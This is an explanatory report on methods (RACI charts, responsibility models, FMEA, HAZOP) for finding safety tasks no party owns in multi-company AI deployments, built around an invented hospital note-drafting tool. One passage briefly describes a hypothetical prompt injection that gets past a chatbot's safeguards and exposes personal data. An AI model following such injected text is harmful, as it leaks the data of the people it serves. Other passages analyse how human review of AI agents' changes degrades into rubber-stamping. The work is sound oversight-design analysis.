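# Systematic methods for finding risks that no party in an AI deployment owns

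## How can a risk in an AI deployment belong to nobody?

An AI deployment is an AI system used in a particular setting, such as a chatbot that answers a bank's customers or a program that writes up a doctor's consultations. Several organisations are usually involved. One trains the underlying model, another builds a product on it, a third connects the product to existing records, and the buyer runs it day to day. Each takes some safety measures, but a risk can belong to nobody when a necessary measure is missing, either because each organisation thinks it is someone else's task or because no one thought of it. Most methods for finding such omissions in advance were developed in other industries. They include charts of responsibility, lists of the ways components fail, and analyses of how people and programs control one another.

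### The parties and what each can see

A party is any organisation or person with a part in building, supplying, testing, running or overseeing the AI system. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 developers of large general-purpose models and searched news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026 for relationships between organisations. Some 13,000 documents yielded a network of about 9,700 organisations, or roughly 4,500 without the rarely mentioned ones. Public documents omit private deals and cover the big developers most thoroughly, so a small vendor that sells to a few clinics may well be missing.

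*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants into six roles: providers of infrastructure such as chips and cloud computing, data providers, model providers, intermediaries that adapt or monitor models, companies that sell finished products, and users. One company may fill several roles at once.

Knowledge is spread unevenly along this chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who knows the model's limitations and typical failures but not how people will use it. The companies in the middle fit the model to a particular use, often with less technical skill than the developer. The user understands that use best but may never hear of failures that others found earlier. The recipient of the result, such as a patient or a loan applicant, had no part in producing it. The names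 of the roles are also unsettled. Reed and colleagues call the company in the middle the "deployer", whereas the European Union's AI Act gives that name to the organisation that puts the system to use. Two parties could therefore read "the deployer shall test the system" and each conclude that the other must do the testing.

### A hospital example

In this invented case, a hospital uses an AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the patient's record. Five parties are involved.

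| Party | Its part | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Hosts the language model | The model and its own test results | The model |
| Product vendor | Builds the tool on the model | The tool's instructions to the model, and the drafts in its own tests | The tool |
| Records supplier | Connects the tool to the patient record | Whether each note reaches the right place | The connection |
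| Hospital | Approves the tool and runs it | Approval papers, complaints, incident reports | Whether and where staff use the tool |
| Clinician | Signs each note | The patient, the conversation and the draft | The wording of that note |

The developer changes the model without changing its name. The vendor's tool keeps requesting the model by that name, and errors in drug doses rise. Nobody is assigned to re-test the tool after such a change.

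Clinicians use real tools of this kind in similar settings. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, followed a 2025 pilot in the English Midlands of a tool built into the patient record, where clinicians checked and corrected each draft after the consultation. Ontario's auditor general reported in May 2026 that, in tests with simulated consultations, 12 of 20 note-taking tools recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). That figure counts tools, not notes, so it doesn't give an error rate for daily practice.

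Changing only the model can alter the notes. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, researchers kept the instructions fixed and replaced an earlier model with a larger one. Accuracy improved markedly. The larger model also wrote longer notes, and longer notes tended to contain more errors of commission (wrong statements rather than omissions), mainly within that model's output. Those errors were a small share of the total, so the replacement was still an improvement, but only testing could show that, and a different replacement might make the notes worse. Hopkins and colleagues write that an update to a base model may introduce new errors into a product without the knowledge of the organisation using it, and that the organisation may be unable to reverse the update.

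Every party in the hospital example can follow its own rules. Suppose the developer runs its usual general tests on the new model, and the model passes. The vendor tests each new version of its own software, but it has not released one. The records supplier confirms that every note lands in the right field of the right record. The hospital requires a new approval when a product's version number changes, and the number has not changed. The clinician reads each draft, corrects what looks wrong and signs it. A wrong but plausible dose still goes into the record, a second clinician prescribes from it, and the patient is harmed, yet an inspector who audited the five parties separately would find that none had broken its own rules.

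Making a clinician responsible for an AI tool's errors doesn't ensure that the clinician will catch them. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* takes the usual professional view that clinicians remain fully responsible for whatever they sign. The paper's own tool once turned *pantoprazole*, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg*, which is Dutch for plant care. Any reader would catch that error, but a dose of 50 milligrams in place of 5 is harder to spot at the end of a long clinic. Reed and colleagues also warn that people who approve an AI system's suggestions may in time start approving them without checking.

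The clinician's signature checks a single note, not the model, and one clinician would also struggle to notice a rise in errors. Suppose wrong doses rise from one note in 500 to one in 100. A clinician who signs 20 notes a day would then see a wrong dose about once a working week instead of once every five weeks, and would have to notice nearly all of them to see a trend.

### Hazards, losses, controls and owners

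The vocabulary for such cases comes largely from safety engineering. A loss is an outcome that the parties or the people affected regard as unacceptable, here an injury to a patient. A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to a loss. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one of the methods described later, Leveson and Thomas (2018) insist on separating hazards from their causes. In the hospital, the hazard is a patient record that contains a wrong dose. The change of model is a cause of that hazard, and the bad conditions arise when the second clinician prescribes from the record.

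A hazard can arise even when no component has broken. Leveson and Thomas describe a case in which an anti-theft device and the ferries carrying the cars all worked as intended. A car rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with a device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Parked cars move this way on a ferry, so the device disabled them on board. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

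A control is any technical, human or contractual measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. Examples include a dose checker and a contract clause that obliges a developer to announce changes. *Risk management* (2018), a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a control a little more broadly, as any measure that maintains or modifies risk, and notes that controls may not always have the effect that people intend or assume. For that reason, a control gap is a needed control that nobody *effectively* carries out, even if a written procedure calls for it.

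The IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* entry reproduces an ISO definition of a risk owner as a person or entity with the "accountability and authority to manage a risk". A risk is therefore unowned if a control gap leaves it open and no single party has accepted the task of closing that gap and also has the means to do it. The means include information and time as well as authority. The hospital has the right to suspend the tool, but that right is of little use while the hospital does not know that the model has changed.

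### Four kinds of control gap

Control gaps come about in different ways. The following sorting is the report's own and not an established classification.

- *Unassigned control*: no party ever received the task. Re-testing after a change of model is the case in the hospital.
- *Control assumed to be elsewhere*: each party believes that another is doing the task. A bank thinks the supplier of its chatbot screens out abusive messages, and the supplier thinks the bank does.
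- *Owner without means*: a named party lacks the authority, information or time to do the task. A safety officer has the duty to halt a faulty system and no access to the switch.
- *Lapsed control*: someone once did the task, and it stopped fitting as the system or its use changed. A company tests its chatbot in English and later opens it to customers who write in Spanish.

One case can contain more than one kind of unowned risk. Any testing behind the hospital's approval covered the old model, so that control lapsed on the day the model changed. The re-test that should have replaced it was an unassigned control. The different kinds need different remedies. Naming a responsible party deals with an unassigned control, but it doesn't help when an owner lacks the means to act, because that owner has already been named.

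Lapsed controls deserve particular attention. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) observes that accidents usually follow a change, planned or unplanned, in the assumptions behind a design's safety. Her cases come from refineries and chemical plants, where changes to equipment are usually made by someone on site, but a hosted AI model can change without anyone at the hospital making the change or knowing about it. Evaluations of note-taking tools are unlikely to detect such changes because, as Cresswell and colleagues point out, most have been short pilots concerned with efficiency and clinicians' satisfaction.

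### Why each party's own review misses the risk

Each party reviews what it manages, but the harm may come from how its choices combine with those of others. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" for the way effects build up as one component's output becomes another's input. Because a party can generally see and control only its own components, some behaviours do not appear when auditors examine the components one by one.

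Neumann and Singh illustrate their argument with a hypothetical workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the combined text a mental health crisis, and a passing complaint becomes a formal report on file. Testing the finished chatbot from outside might reveal that something had gone wrong, but often not which combination of components caused it. Neumann and Singh did not measure how often such cascades do harm, but the case for looking across parties does not depend on the harm being frequent.

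Commercial secrecy makes this problem worse. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation may be unaware of a risk in an AI system it uses: a supplier knows of the risk but does not disclose it, a supplier does not know that it created the risk, or the risk arises only when several suppliers' technologies interact. More openness between the parties would help in the first case, but in the third there may be nothing to disclose until somebody examines the technologies together.

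### Acting before harm and blame after it

"Whose risk is it?" can mean who will act before harm occurs, or who is legally and morally to blame afterwards. This report is about the first, practical question.

An organisation can be answerable for a harm even if nobody was managing the risk beforehand. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated organisation that uses the AI system primarily responsible to the regulator, while taking more account of its suppliers' contributions. On that view, a court or regulator might well hold a hospital answerable for a wrong dose, even though nobody had re-tested the AI tool involved for months.

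Most of the literature is about blame. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) named the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a government's decisions when so many officials contribute to them in so many ways. Braham and van Hees later distinguished two situations within it. In a "responsibility void", none of the people whose actions combined to produce an outcome is responsible for it. In fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The hospital case looks more like fragmented responsibility, at least if the developer should have announced the change and the hospital should have asked about changes.

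Writers on AI have extended the idea to cases involving more than one company. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists supply chains and outsourcing among the conditions under which accountability breaks down, along with actively shifting blame to other parties, users or the AI system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. The outside companies that build and maintain that software are often neither model providers nor system providers under the EU's AI Act, so the Act's duties for those roles do not apply to them.

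Thompson (2017) later turned to prevention, proposing in *Designing Responsibility* that organisations assign specific people to monitor their structure and correct its defects before the next disaster. These overseers need independence and detailed knowledge, and he admits that the two conflict, since the best-informed people tend to be insiders. He also concedes the irony that his solution to the problem of too many hands is to add more of them, with more precisely defined duties.

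Researchers disagree about how to define those duties for healthcare AI. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, report that some authors want to distribute responsibilities clearly among the parties and others want to share them. They themselves favour joint accountability, partly because it encourages parties to exchange information, which would help the hospital learn of the model change. However, when five parties are jointly responsible for a re-test, each can easily expect another to run it. Thompson's overseers would avoid that problem, but someone has to appoint them, and no single board or manager has authority over the developer, the vendor, the records supplier and the hospital.

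## What does a responsibility chart show, and what does it miss?

The most familiar way to give every task an owner is to list the tasks and name someone for each. Project managers often use a RACI chart, a table that marks who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, by Smith and Erwin, presents charting as a way to find the ambiguous parts of a process so that managers from different groups can discuss and settle their differences. Charting needs no special software or engineering knowledge.

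### Building and reading a chart

Several universities publish guides for their own project staff, and together they give roughly this procedure:

1. *List the activities* down the left-hand side. In the University of Washington's *How to Create a Responsibility Assignment Matrix (RAM)* (2024), this step comes first, and the list can include meetings and decisions as well as documents.
2. *List the parties* along the top. Inside one organisation these are job titles, but in an AI deployment they may be whole companies.
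3. *Fill in the cells.* UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)* defines the responsible person (R) as the one who does the work and the accountable person (A) as the one who ultimately answers for it. Consulted parties (C) give an opinion, and informed parties (I) receive news of progress.
4. *Check the letters.* The University of Essex's *Responsibility matrix* requires every task to have a responsible role and an accountable one, and allows no task more than one accountable role.
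5. *Read the rows for gaps and the columns for overload.* A row without an R or an A is a task without an owner. For columns, UConn's *The Benefits of RACI Charting* (2017) suggests questions. If a column holds many Rs, can that person keep up with the work? If it has no empty cells, does that person really need to take part in everything?
6. *Agree the chart* with everyone named in it.

Each row may have only one A because, when parties are jointly accountable for a task, each can leave it to another. Several parties may still share the work.

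If a row has no owner, the University of Washington advises raising it with the project manager. That works inside one organisation, but the hospital and its suppliers have no common manager, so they have to negotiate the entry.

### The hospital's chart, drawn twice

Suppose the hospital charts responsibilities for its note-taking tool and asks each party what it does to keep the notes safe. The chart might look like this, where a dash means the party has no part in the activity.

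| Activity | Model developer | Product vendor | Records supplier | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a new model before release | A, R | – | – | – | – |
| Test a new version of the tool | – | A, R | C | I | – |
| Confirm that notes reach the right field | – | C | A, R | I | – |
| Approve the tool, and again if its version number changes | – | C | C | A, R | I |
| Check and sign each note | – | – | – | – | A, R |

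This chart is good by the usual rules because each row has one A and at least one R, and no column looks crowded. But nobody at the hospital will re-test the tool, even if the developer changes the model and wrong doses rise.

Now suppose someone at the meeting asks what happens when the model changes and the version number doesn't.

| Activity | Model developer | Product vendor | Records supplier | Hospital | Clinician |
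|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a new model before release | A, R | – | – | – | – |
| Test a new version of the tool | – | A, R | C | I | – |
| Confirm that notes reach the right field | – | C | A, R | I | – |
| Approve the tool, and again if its version number changes | – | C | C | A, R | I |
| Check and sign each note | – | – | – | – | A, R |
| **Re-test the tool after a change of model** | **–** | **–** | **–** | **–** | **–** |

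The gap is now obvious, but only because someone asked the question. Reading the rows can reveal a listed task that nobody owns, but not a task that nobody listed, and unassigned controls are often missing from the list. The parties were also poorly placed to think of this one, because they listed what they do themselves, and four of the five are affected by a change of model but don't make it.

In the new row, the hospital might be accountable for the re-test and the vendor responsible for doing it, but the vendor can't start until it learns that the model has changed. The chart therefore needs another row, "announce a change of model", with the developer accountable and the vendor and hospital informed. If the developer refuses, the re-test will have a named owner that can't carry it out because it doesn't know when the model changes.

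### Charts that cross company boundaries

Cloud computing has had charts of this kind for years. A "shared responsibility model" shows a company that rents computers and storage from a cloud provider which security tasks the provider performs and which the company must do itself. An article from ISACA, a professional association for information technology governance, applies the idea to AI by comparing the model provider to a car manufacturer, the company that builds a product on the model to a dealership, and the customer to the driver, who has to check the accuracy of the AI system's output. The comparison fits the hospital's clinician quite well, but a model provider can replace a model that is already in use, whereas a car manufacturer doesn't normally replace the engine of a car it has sold.

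The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes a much larger matrix. The current version has 247 control objectives in 18 subject areas, with an ownership entry for each (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Separate guidance covers five roles: cloud provider, model provider, application provider, "orchestrated service provider" and AI customer. A company can use a 320-question questionnaire to assess itself or a supplier.

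A published matrix like this can supply rows that a team would not have thought of. The Alliance compared its list with AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, and found 104 control objectives with no counterpart there. AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of them to other standards, such as those for physical security and staffing. The other seven were real additions, including rehearsing the response to an AI incident. Comparing two lists takes little effort, but it can only find rows that the compiler of one of them had already thought of. Of the 247 objectives, 85 have no counterpart in the European Union's AI Act, but that doesn't mean 85 risks have no owner, because the Act was never meant to prescribe things like data-centre security.

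The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is stricter about ownership. It divides an AI system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider), breaks these into components, and aims for exactly one accountable party for each component. One of its hypothetical examples is a prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an AI system text that it wrongly follows as instructions. The attack gets past a customer-service chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data. Working back from this failure, CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks, the platform provider for keeping customers' systems isolated from one another, the application developer for checking inputs and restricting access to data, and the organisation using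 the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach.

CoSAI doesn't always follow its own rule. Its list of evidence requirements names two accountable parties for three of the five layers, and it prescribes "shared accountability" between two companies for the most autonomous AI agents. These may be slips in a first version, but they may also show how hard it is to name a single owner when two suppliers' products act together.

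CoSAI warns that healthcare organisations without clear assignments cannot determine who validates model changes, yet none of its component charts has a row for re-testing after the model changes. The nearest entries are elsewhere in the framework. Model providers are to document changes and publish version information. A customer that builds its own product on a hosted platform, as the vendor does, is assigned "model evaluation", which could easily mean evaluating the model once, when choosing it. For a customer that buys finished software, as the hospital does, the entry in the model layer is "N/A". A hospital that copied these charts unchanged could follow a recognised standard and still have no one assigned to re-test the model after a change.

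The component charts also replace "consulted" and "informed" with "support" and "not involved", so they show who helps with a task but not who must be told about it. The hospital's re-test depends on that information.

However, CoSAI doesn't expect anyone to copy the charts unchanged. Its planning phase includes a review of past incidents, and the 90-day implementation phase that follows ends with tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined event. An overnight model change by the developer would be a good event for the hospital's exercise, but the exercise will cover it only if someone chooses it.

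Accountability is also weaker between companies than within one. Inside a company, the accountable manager can usually instruct the responsible employee. In CoSAI's chart for content filtering, the model provider is accountable and the customer organisation is responsible, but if the customer is a hospital, the provider has no authority over its staff. Only a contract can create similar authority, so CoSAI tells organisations to settle consequences and remedies in their contracts, in addition to any duties the law places on providers and deployers.

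### What nine interviews can test

Engel and Duske (2025) developed a RACI chart for governing AI inside a large company in *AI Governance in Large-Scale Organizations*. They drew the core activities and roles from existing literature and evaluated the chart through interviews with nine AI governance leaders at multinational organisations. The chart covers both the organisation as a whole and individual AI systems. It centralises accountability with top executives and spreads responsibility for doing the work among specialised AI roles.

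Interviews like these test whether experienced people recognise the activities and find the assignments workable, which is useful because practitioners won't use a chart they reject. The interviews can't test whether a company with the chart finds more missing controls than one without it. For that, researchers would need to give the chart to only some teams, or apply it to a deployment with a known gap. Leaders who have all overlooked the same activity will also approve a chart that omits it. And the study concerns responsibility within large organisations, whereas the hospital's gap lies between five parties.

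### Responsibility modelling

Research on dependable computer systems produced a more detailed relative of RACI, the responsibility model. *Responsibility Modelling*, by Lock, Sommerville and Storer, traces the idea to a 1993 method called ORDIT. A responsibility model is a diagram with three main elements: responsibilities, the agents who hold them, and the resources they need, including information. An agent can be a person, a role or an organisation. The model also records who is subordinate to whom.

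The method has found at least one real gap between organisations. Lock and his co-authors modelled a flood emergency plan for Carlisle, in northern England, that required several services to work together. Their diagram contained a responsibility called "collect evacuee information" with no agent attached, because the plan never stated which agency should do it. The plan had been approved with this control unassigned, and the gap came to light before a flood. The plan did mention the task, though, which made the gap easier to find than if the task had been left out entirely.

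Listing the resources needed for each responsibility reveals problems that a RACI chart would not show. In the county of Cumbria, several organisations relied on lists of people to evacuate from areas at risk of flooding. The lists left out temporary residents of caravan parks, so the parks appeared to have no population. A RACI chart could have had a name in every cell and still not revealed this omission. *Responsibility Modelling for Civil Emergency Planning*, by Sommerville, Storer and Lock, looks for such faults by analysing information needs with prompts adapted from HAZOP, a hazard study from the chemical industry. For each resource, the team considers what would happen if it arrived early, late or never, or if it were insufficient or incorrect.

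These prompts could help the hospital find its missing row. For example, the hospital needs test results for the existing activity "approve the tool". Under the prompt "incorrect", the team has to consider how those results could be wrong, and one answer is that they describe a model no longer in use. The team could then easily ask who would know that and who would repeat the tests. This doesn't require anyone to think of re-testing at the outset, but someone still has to think of the model changing after approval.

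#### Six weaknesses

Sommerville's *Models for Responsibility Assignment* lists six ways an assignment of responsibilities can fail. This report adds the hospital cases and the judgements about RACI in this table as illustrations.

| Weakness | Meaning | Possible case in a hospital | Would a RACI chart reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | No agent has the task | Nobody re-tests after a model change | Only if the task has a row |
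| Duplicated | Several agents each do it, perhaps differently | Two parties correct drug names from different lists | Only if both appear in the same row |
| Uncommunicated | A role has the task, but its holder doesn't know | A new manager never learns that the job includes reading suppliers' notices | Only if the holder sees the chart |
| Misassigned | The holder lacks the competence or resources | A clinician is supposed to notice changes in the model | No |
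| Overloaded | The holder has too many tasks to do them all properly | One person re-tests every AI tool in the building | Partly, from a crowded column |
| Fragile | Nobody can stand in for the holder | Only one person can suspend the tool | Partly, from a lone R |

Sommerville says that tasks most often go unassigned when designers consider only normal operation and overlook exceptions. He advises checking that every responsibility has an agent who will act when things go wrong, as well as one for normal operation. A simple way to add that check to a RACI chart would be a second column of names headed "if this fails".

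Misassignment and overload are forms of what this report calls an owner without means. The list has no exact place for a control assumed to be elsewhere, which resembles duplication in reverse because each party expects the other to act and neither does. The list also omits lapsed controls, although Sommerville notes that many assignments are historical and that nobody may have updated them as the organisation changed. Responsibility models go out of date in the same way.

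#### A version for AI

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, adapted responsibility modelling to AI systems whose failure can injure people. Their model is built from statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where the actor is a person, institution or AI system and the occurrence is a decision, action or omission. They distinguish having a task from causing an outcome, and both of these from moral responsibility and legal liability. An AI system can therefore have a task and cause harm without being open to blame.

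A team of specialists starts with the people and systems involved in daily operation and lists the information and actions they depend on. It then works backwards to the developers, data suppliers and others who produced those things. Once the diagram is complete, the team applies guide words to each occurrence: insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated, missing, early or late, and incorrect.

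Ryan and colleagues tried the method on a tool they were developing for patients with type 2 diabetes. The tool predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. When the team applied the word "insufficient" to the software libraries behind the tool, they noted that the libraries' quality was unknown and added a task to assess them. Applying the same word to the training data led to a quality check by the AI developer. The team also proposed following patients' progress to see how accurate the predictions remained over time, which is close to the task the hospital lacks.

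The analysis also found that many of the problems began with developers or data suppliers, but several of the safeguards relied on the clinician to question the prediction, talk to the patient and apply professional judgement. Ryan and colleagues concluded that the tool might increase the clinician's burden of risk and lengthen consultations. A RACI chart would record the safeguards as a few more Rs in the clinician's column, but it would not show either of these effects.

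This is evidence that the method can produce useful new tasks when its inventors use it, but not that another team would find the same ones. Their other example, a model of the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, is weaker evidence because they built it from the accident investigation's findings. They acknowledge this, and write that validation still requires showing that the method has helped to identify and relieve real problems.

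### A name in a cell is not control

A responsibility chart records an agreement about who should do a task, but it doesn't show whether they do it or could do it. Sommerville gives an example from a British hospital, where his colleagues observed how staff found beds for incoming patients. An admissions secretary allocated beds from a database, and ward nurses were supposed to update it whenever a patient left. A RACI chart would have shown someone assigned to every task.

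In practice the database was rarely accurate. Nurses put patients first and updated it late. Sometimes they deliberately left a bed marked as occupied to keep it for a patient they knew whose operation was already planned. The bed manager, a former nurse, knew this, so when the database showed no free beds, she telephoned the wards or walked round the hospital looking for one. The manager with authority over bed allocation could not order the nurses to change, because they reported through a different branch of the hospital.

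The arrangement worked reasonably well, and even the administrators accepted that it often balanced patients' needs against efficiency. But a safety analyst who relied on the chart would have misdescribed how the hospital worked. Sommerville thinks the best way to learn who really does what is to observe people closely at work, but concedes that few organisations have the time or money for it. Asking people isn't enough, because they forget some of their responsibilities and struggle to describe others. Some organisations also prefer to leave responsibility vague so that they can avoid blame later.

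#### Authority without understanding

A responsibility chart can also name someone who has too much to check to fulfil the responsibility. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines a responsibility vacuum as a situation in which a decision has taken effect but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Authority means the formal right to trigger the decision, and capacity means the ability to work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, what it does and how it might go wrong. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju had used the term "responsibility vacuum" in 2025 for scattered responsibility in monitoring healthcare AI.

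Romanchuk and Bondar consider software development in which AI agents write changes to a program, automated tests run on each change, and a human reviewer approves it. They compare the number of decisions that need approval each day, *G*, with the number that a person can properly check each day, *H*. When *G* is no larger than *H*, approval can mean that the reviewer understands the change. When *G* is far larger, the reviewer still approves changes but checks only whether the automated tests passed.

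Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for reviews and needs 20 minutes to understand one change.

| Changes per day (*G*) | Changes the reviewer can check (*H*) | Minutes available for each | *G* ÷ *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | 30 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 18 | 20 | 1 |
| 36 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| 90 | 18 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose also that any reviewer needs at least ten minutes to understand such a change. If there are more than 36 changes a day, a reviewer who divides the time equally among them understands none. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a threshold of this kind always exists, and that crossing it changes the nature of the review rather than making it gradually worse. Five reviewers could handle 90 changes a day, but running more agents is easier than hiring more reviewers. Better tools or training would move the threshold without removing it.

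They also argue that adding automated tests makes the problem worse. A test result is quicker to read than the code change, so a reviewer short of time relies more on the results and less on the code.

Romanchuk and Bondar derive their conclusion from a set of conditions, which include individual approval of every decision, pressure to move quickly, and no one who owns decisions in batches. They did not observe reviewers or estimate the threshold, and they state that their claim needs no such estimate. Some of the conditions are open to question. A reviewer facing 90 changes could study the 18 riskiest and approve the rest without studying them, and would then still understand a fifth of the changes. Automated tests may also make software safer while reducing how well any one person understands it. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that tests improve correctness, but they object that no individual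 can then take responsibility for the decision. That matters a great deal for blame but less for preventing harm, as long as somebody is looking after the tests.

The same objection applies to the clinician's row in the hospital chart. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking 20 notes a day takes an hour. A clinician with only 20 minutes has one minute for each note, but the chart would look the same because its letters don't show workload. The University of Essex mentions a variant of RACI with separate letters for the person who verifies a task and the person who signs it off. The clinician would hold both letters but might only have time to sign.

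Romanchuk and Bondar's definition also covers cases that their argument about numbers does not, such as a change to the hospital's model. This is a single decision and no one is overworked, but no one has both authority and understanding. The developer has the authority to make the change but doesn't know how the new model will behave in this hospital's notes. The hospital could find out by testing, but has no say in the change.

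### Owning the whole instead of each decision

One answer is to stop attaching ownership to individual decisions. Romanchuk and Bondar offer three options: limit the number of decisions to what people can check, make someone responsible for batches or for the whole system, or let the automated system decide and treat the results as the organisation's liability. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) takes the system-level approach. It introduces an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything an AI agent does and can't delegate that accountability, even when the agent passes work to other agents. The Alliance added this role because it had designed its earlier matrix for more ordinary AI services.

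For example, the hospital could appoint one person to own the accuracy of all AI-drafted notes. Suppose, as before, that wrong doses rise from one note in 500 to one in 100. A weekly sample of 500 notes would contain about one wrong dose before the change of model and about five after it. Checking the sample at three minutes a note would take 25 hours a week, but it could reveal the rise within a week or two, while a single clinician might never notice it. The owner would accept that wrong doses outside the sample go uncaught. Romanchuk and Bondar likewise say that such an arrangement involves accepting this kind of overall risk.

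Naming an owner helps only if that person has those 25 hours, the power to suspend the tool, and something reliable to compare the notes with, such as recordings of the consultations.

With those means, an owner of results has an advantage over the owner of a listed activity, because the extra wrong doses would turn up in the sample even if nobody had thought to re-test after the model changed. But by then they would also be in patients' records. To find the missing task earlier, someone has to generate the chart's rows systematically, either by going through the ways each part of the system can fail or, as STPA does, by deriving duties from the hazards.

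## Can failure lists and guide words find gaps between organisations?

Many industries look for missing safety measures by listing what can go wrong with each part of a system or each step of a process. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) does this for components, and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) does it for steps, using guide words such as "no" or "late". Potts (2014) notes that such methods have a long history in transport, nuclear power and the military. Either could find tasks missing from the hospital's responsibility chart, provided the team examines the part of the system or process where those tasks belong.

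### FMEA and the control hidden in a score

An FMEA team lists the components of a system and writes down what each should do, how it could fail, what would follow, and which controls already exist. It then rates each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection. The detection scale runs the opposite way from what most newcomers expect. A score of 1 means that someone will almost certainly catch the failure before it does harm, and 10 means that almost nobody will. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number:

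risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team usually starts with the highest numbers. Suppose the vendor of the hospital's note-taking tool carries out an FMEA. One line might look like this:

| Component | Failure | Effect | Existing control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note drafting | Writes a wrong dose | Another clinician prescribes it and the patient is harmed | Clinician checks the draft | 9 | 4 | 2 | 72 |

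The vendor scores detection at 2 because it trusts the clinician to catch a wrong dose. The number is then 9 × 4 × 2 = 72, so if the vendor's rule is to act on any number above 100, this line needs no action. But if the clinician signs without checking, detection is 8 and the number is 9 × 4 × 8 = 288. The vendor's product is the same in both cases. The fourfold increase comes entirely from a control that belongs to someone else, and the vendor can't see whether anyone carries it out.

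In its own FMEA, the hospital might likewise trust the vendor to test for dose errors and so score occurrence at 2 instead of 4, which would halve its risk priority number. Each party's analysis would then look reassuring but depend on the other's work.

The scores also go out of date. If the developer changes the model and wrong doses become common enough to score 7 for occurrence, the true number without a clinician's check is 9 × 7 × 8 = 504, but the vendor's spreadsheet will still show 72 until someone updates it.

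A simple precaution is to write beside each control the name of the party that performs it, then recalculate the number without the controls that other parties perform. A vendor that saw 72 next to 288 would have good reason to ask how much time clinicians have for checking.

### HAZOP and the late notice

HAZOP starts from the design intent, meaning what designers intend to happen at each step. The team combines a guide word with that intent to produce a deviation, then looks for its causes, its consequences and existing safeguards against it.

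Suppose the vendor's contract says that the developer will give notice 14 days before changing the model. The HAZOP entries for that handover might be:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The vendor receives no notice | The developer regards the change as routine | The tool runs on an untested model indefinitely | The vendor repeats its tests every week, with or without a notice |
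| Late | The notice arrives after the change | The developer announces changes in a monthly bulletin | The tool runs on an untested model until someone re-tests it | The developer keeps the old model available until the vendor has finished testing |

The hospital needs a way to discover the change without being told, in case there is "no" notice, and a period in which both models are available, in case notice is "late". Even a short delay could matter. If the hospital produces 400 notes a day and goes five days without a re-test, the untested model drafts 2,000 notes. At one wrong dose in 100 notes, 20 would contain a wrong dose, compared with four at the old rate of one in 500.

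A HAZOP also needs repeating as a system changes. *Effective revalidation of risk assessments*, guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), describes a "Delta HAZOP", which concentrates on what has changed since the previous study. The reasoning is that a third full study of the same plant tends to find little that is new, while small changes may have weakened the safeguards. This directly targets lapsed controls, but the team has to know what has changed, and the hospital doesn't.

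### Good at parts, weak between them

*Implementing safety assessments and management systems* (Silveira and Caruso, 2018) describes FMEA and HAZOP as widely recognised and applied across industry, so a hospital or vendor can probably find someone who has used one of them. A basic FMEA needs only a spreadsheet and a few people who know the component well. HAZOP takes more effort because several specialists have to work through every step together.

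They are particularly good at faults inside one party's product. The records supplier, for example, could list the ways its connection might fail: it could file a note under the wrong patient, file it twice or cut off the last line. Each failure suggests a check that the supplier can build and test on its own. (How FMEA's findings compare with those of STPA on the same system is a question for the controlled studies discussed later.)

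An FMEA has trouble at the boundary between organisations because it defines a failure as a component not doing its job. After the change of model, every component still does its job, as the rental cars and the ferries did.

HAZOP has a similar difficulty, because a team can only identify deviations from something that was intended. The example above began with a contract clause about notices, but in practice the hospital may have no such clause. A team reviewing the existing process would then have no notice to apply the guide word "no" to.

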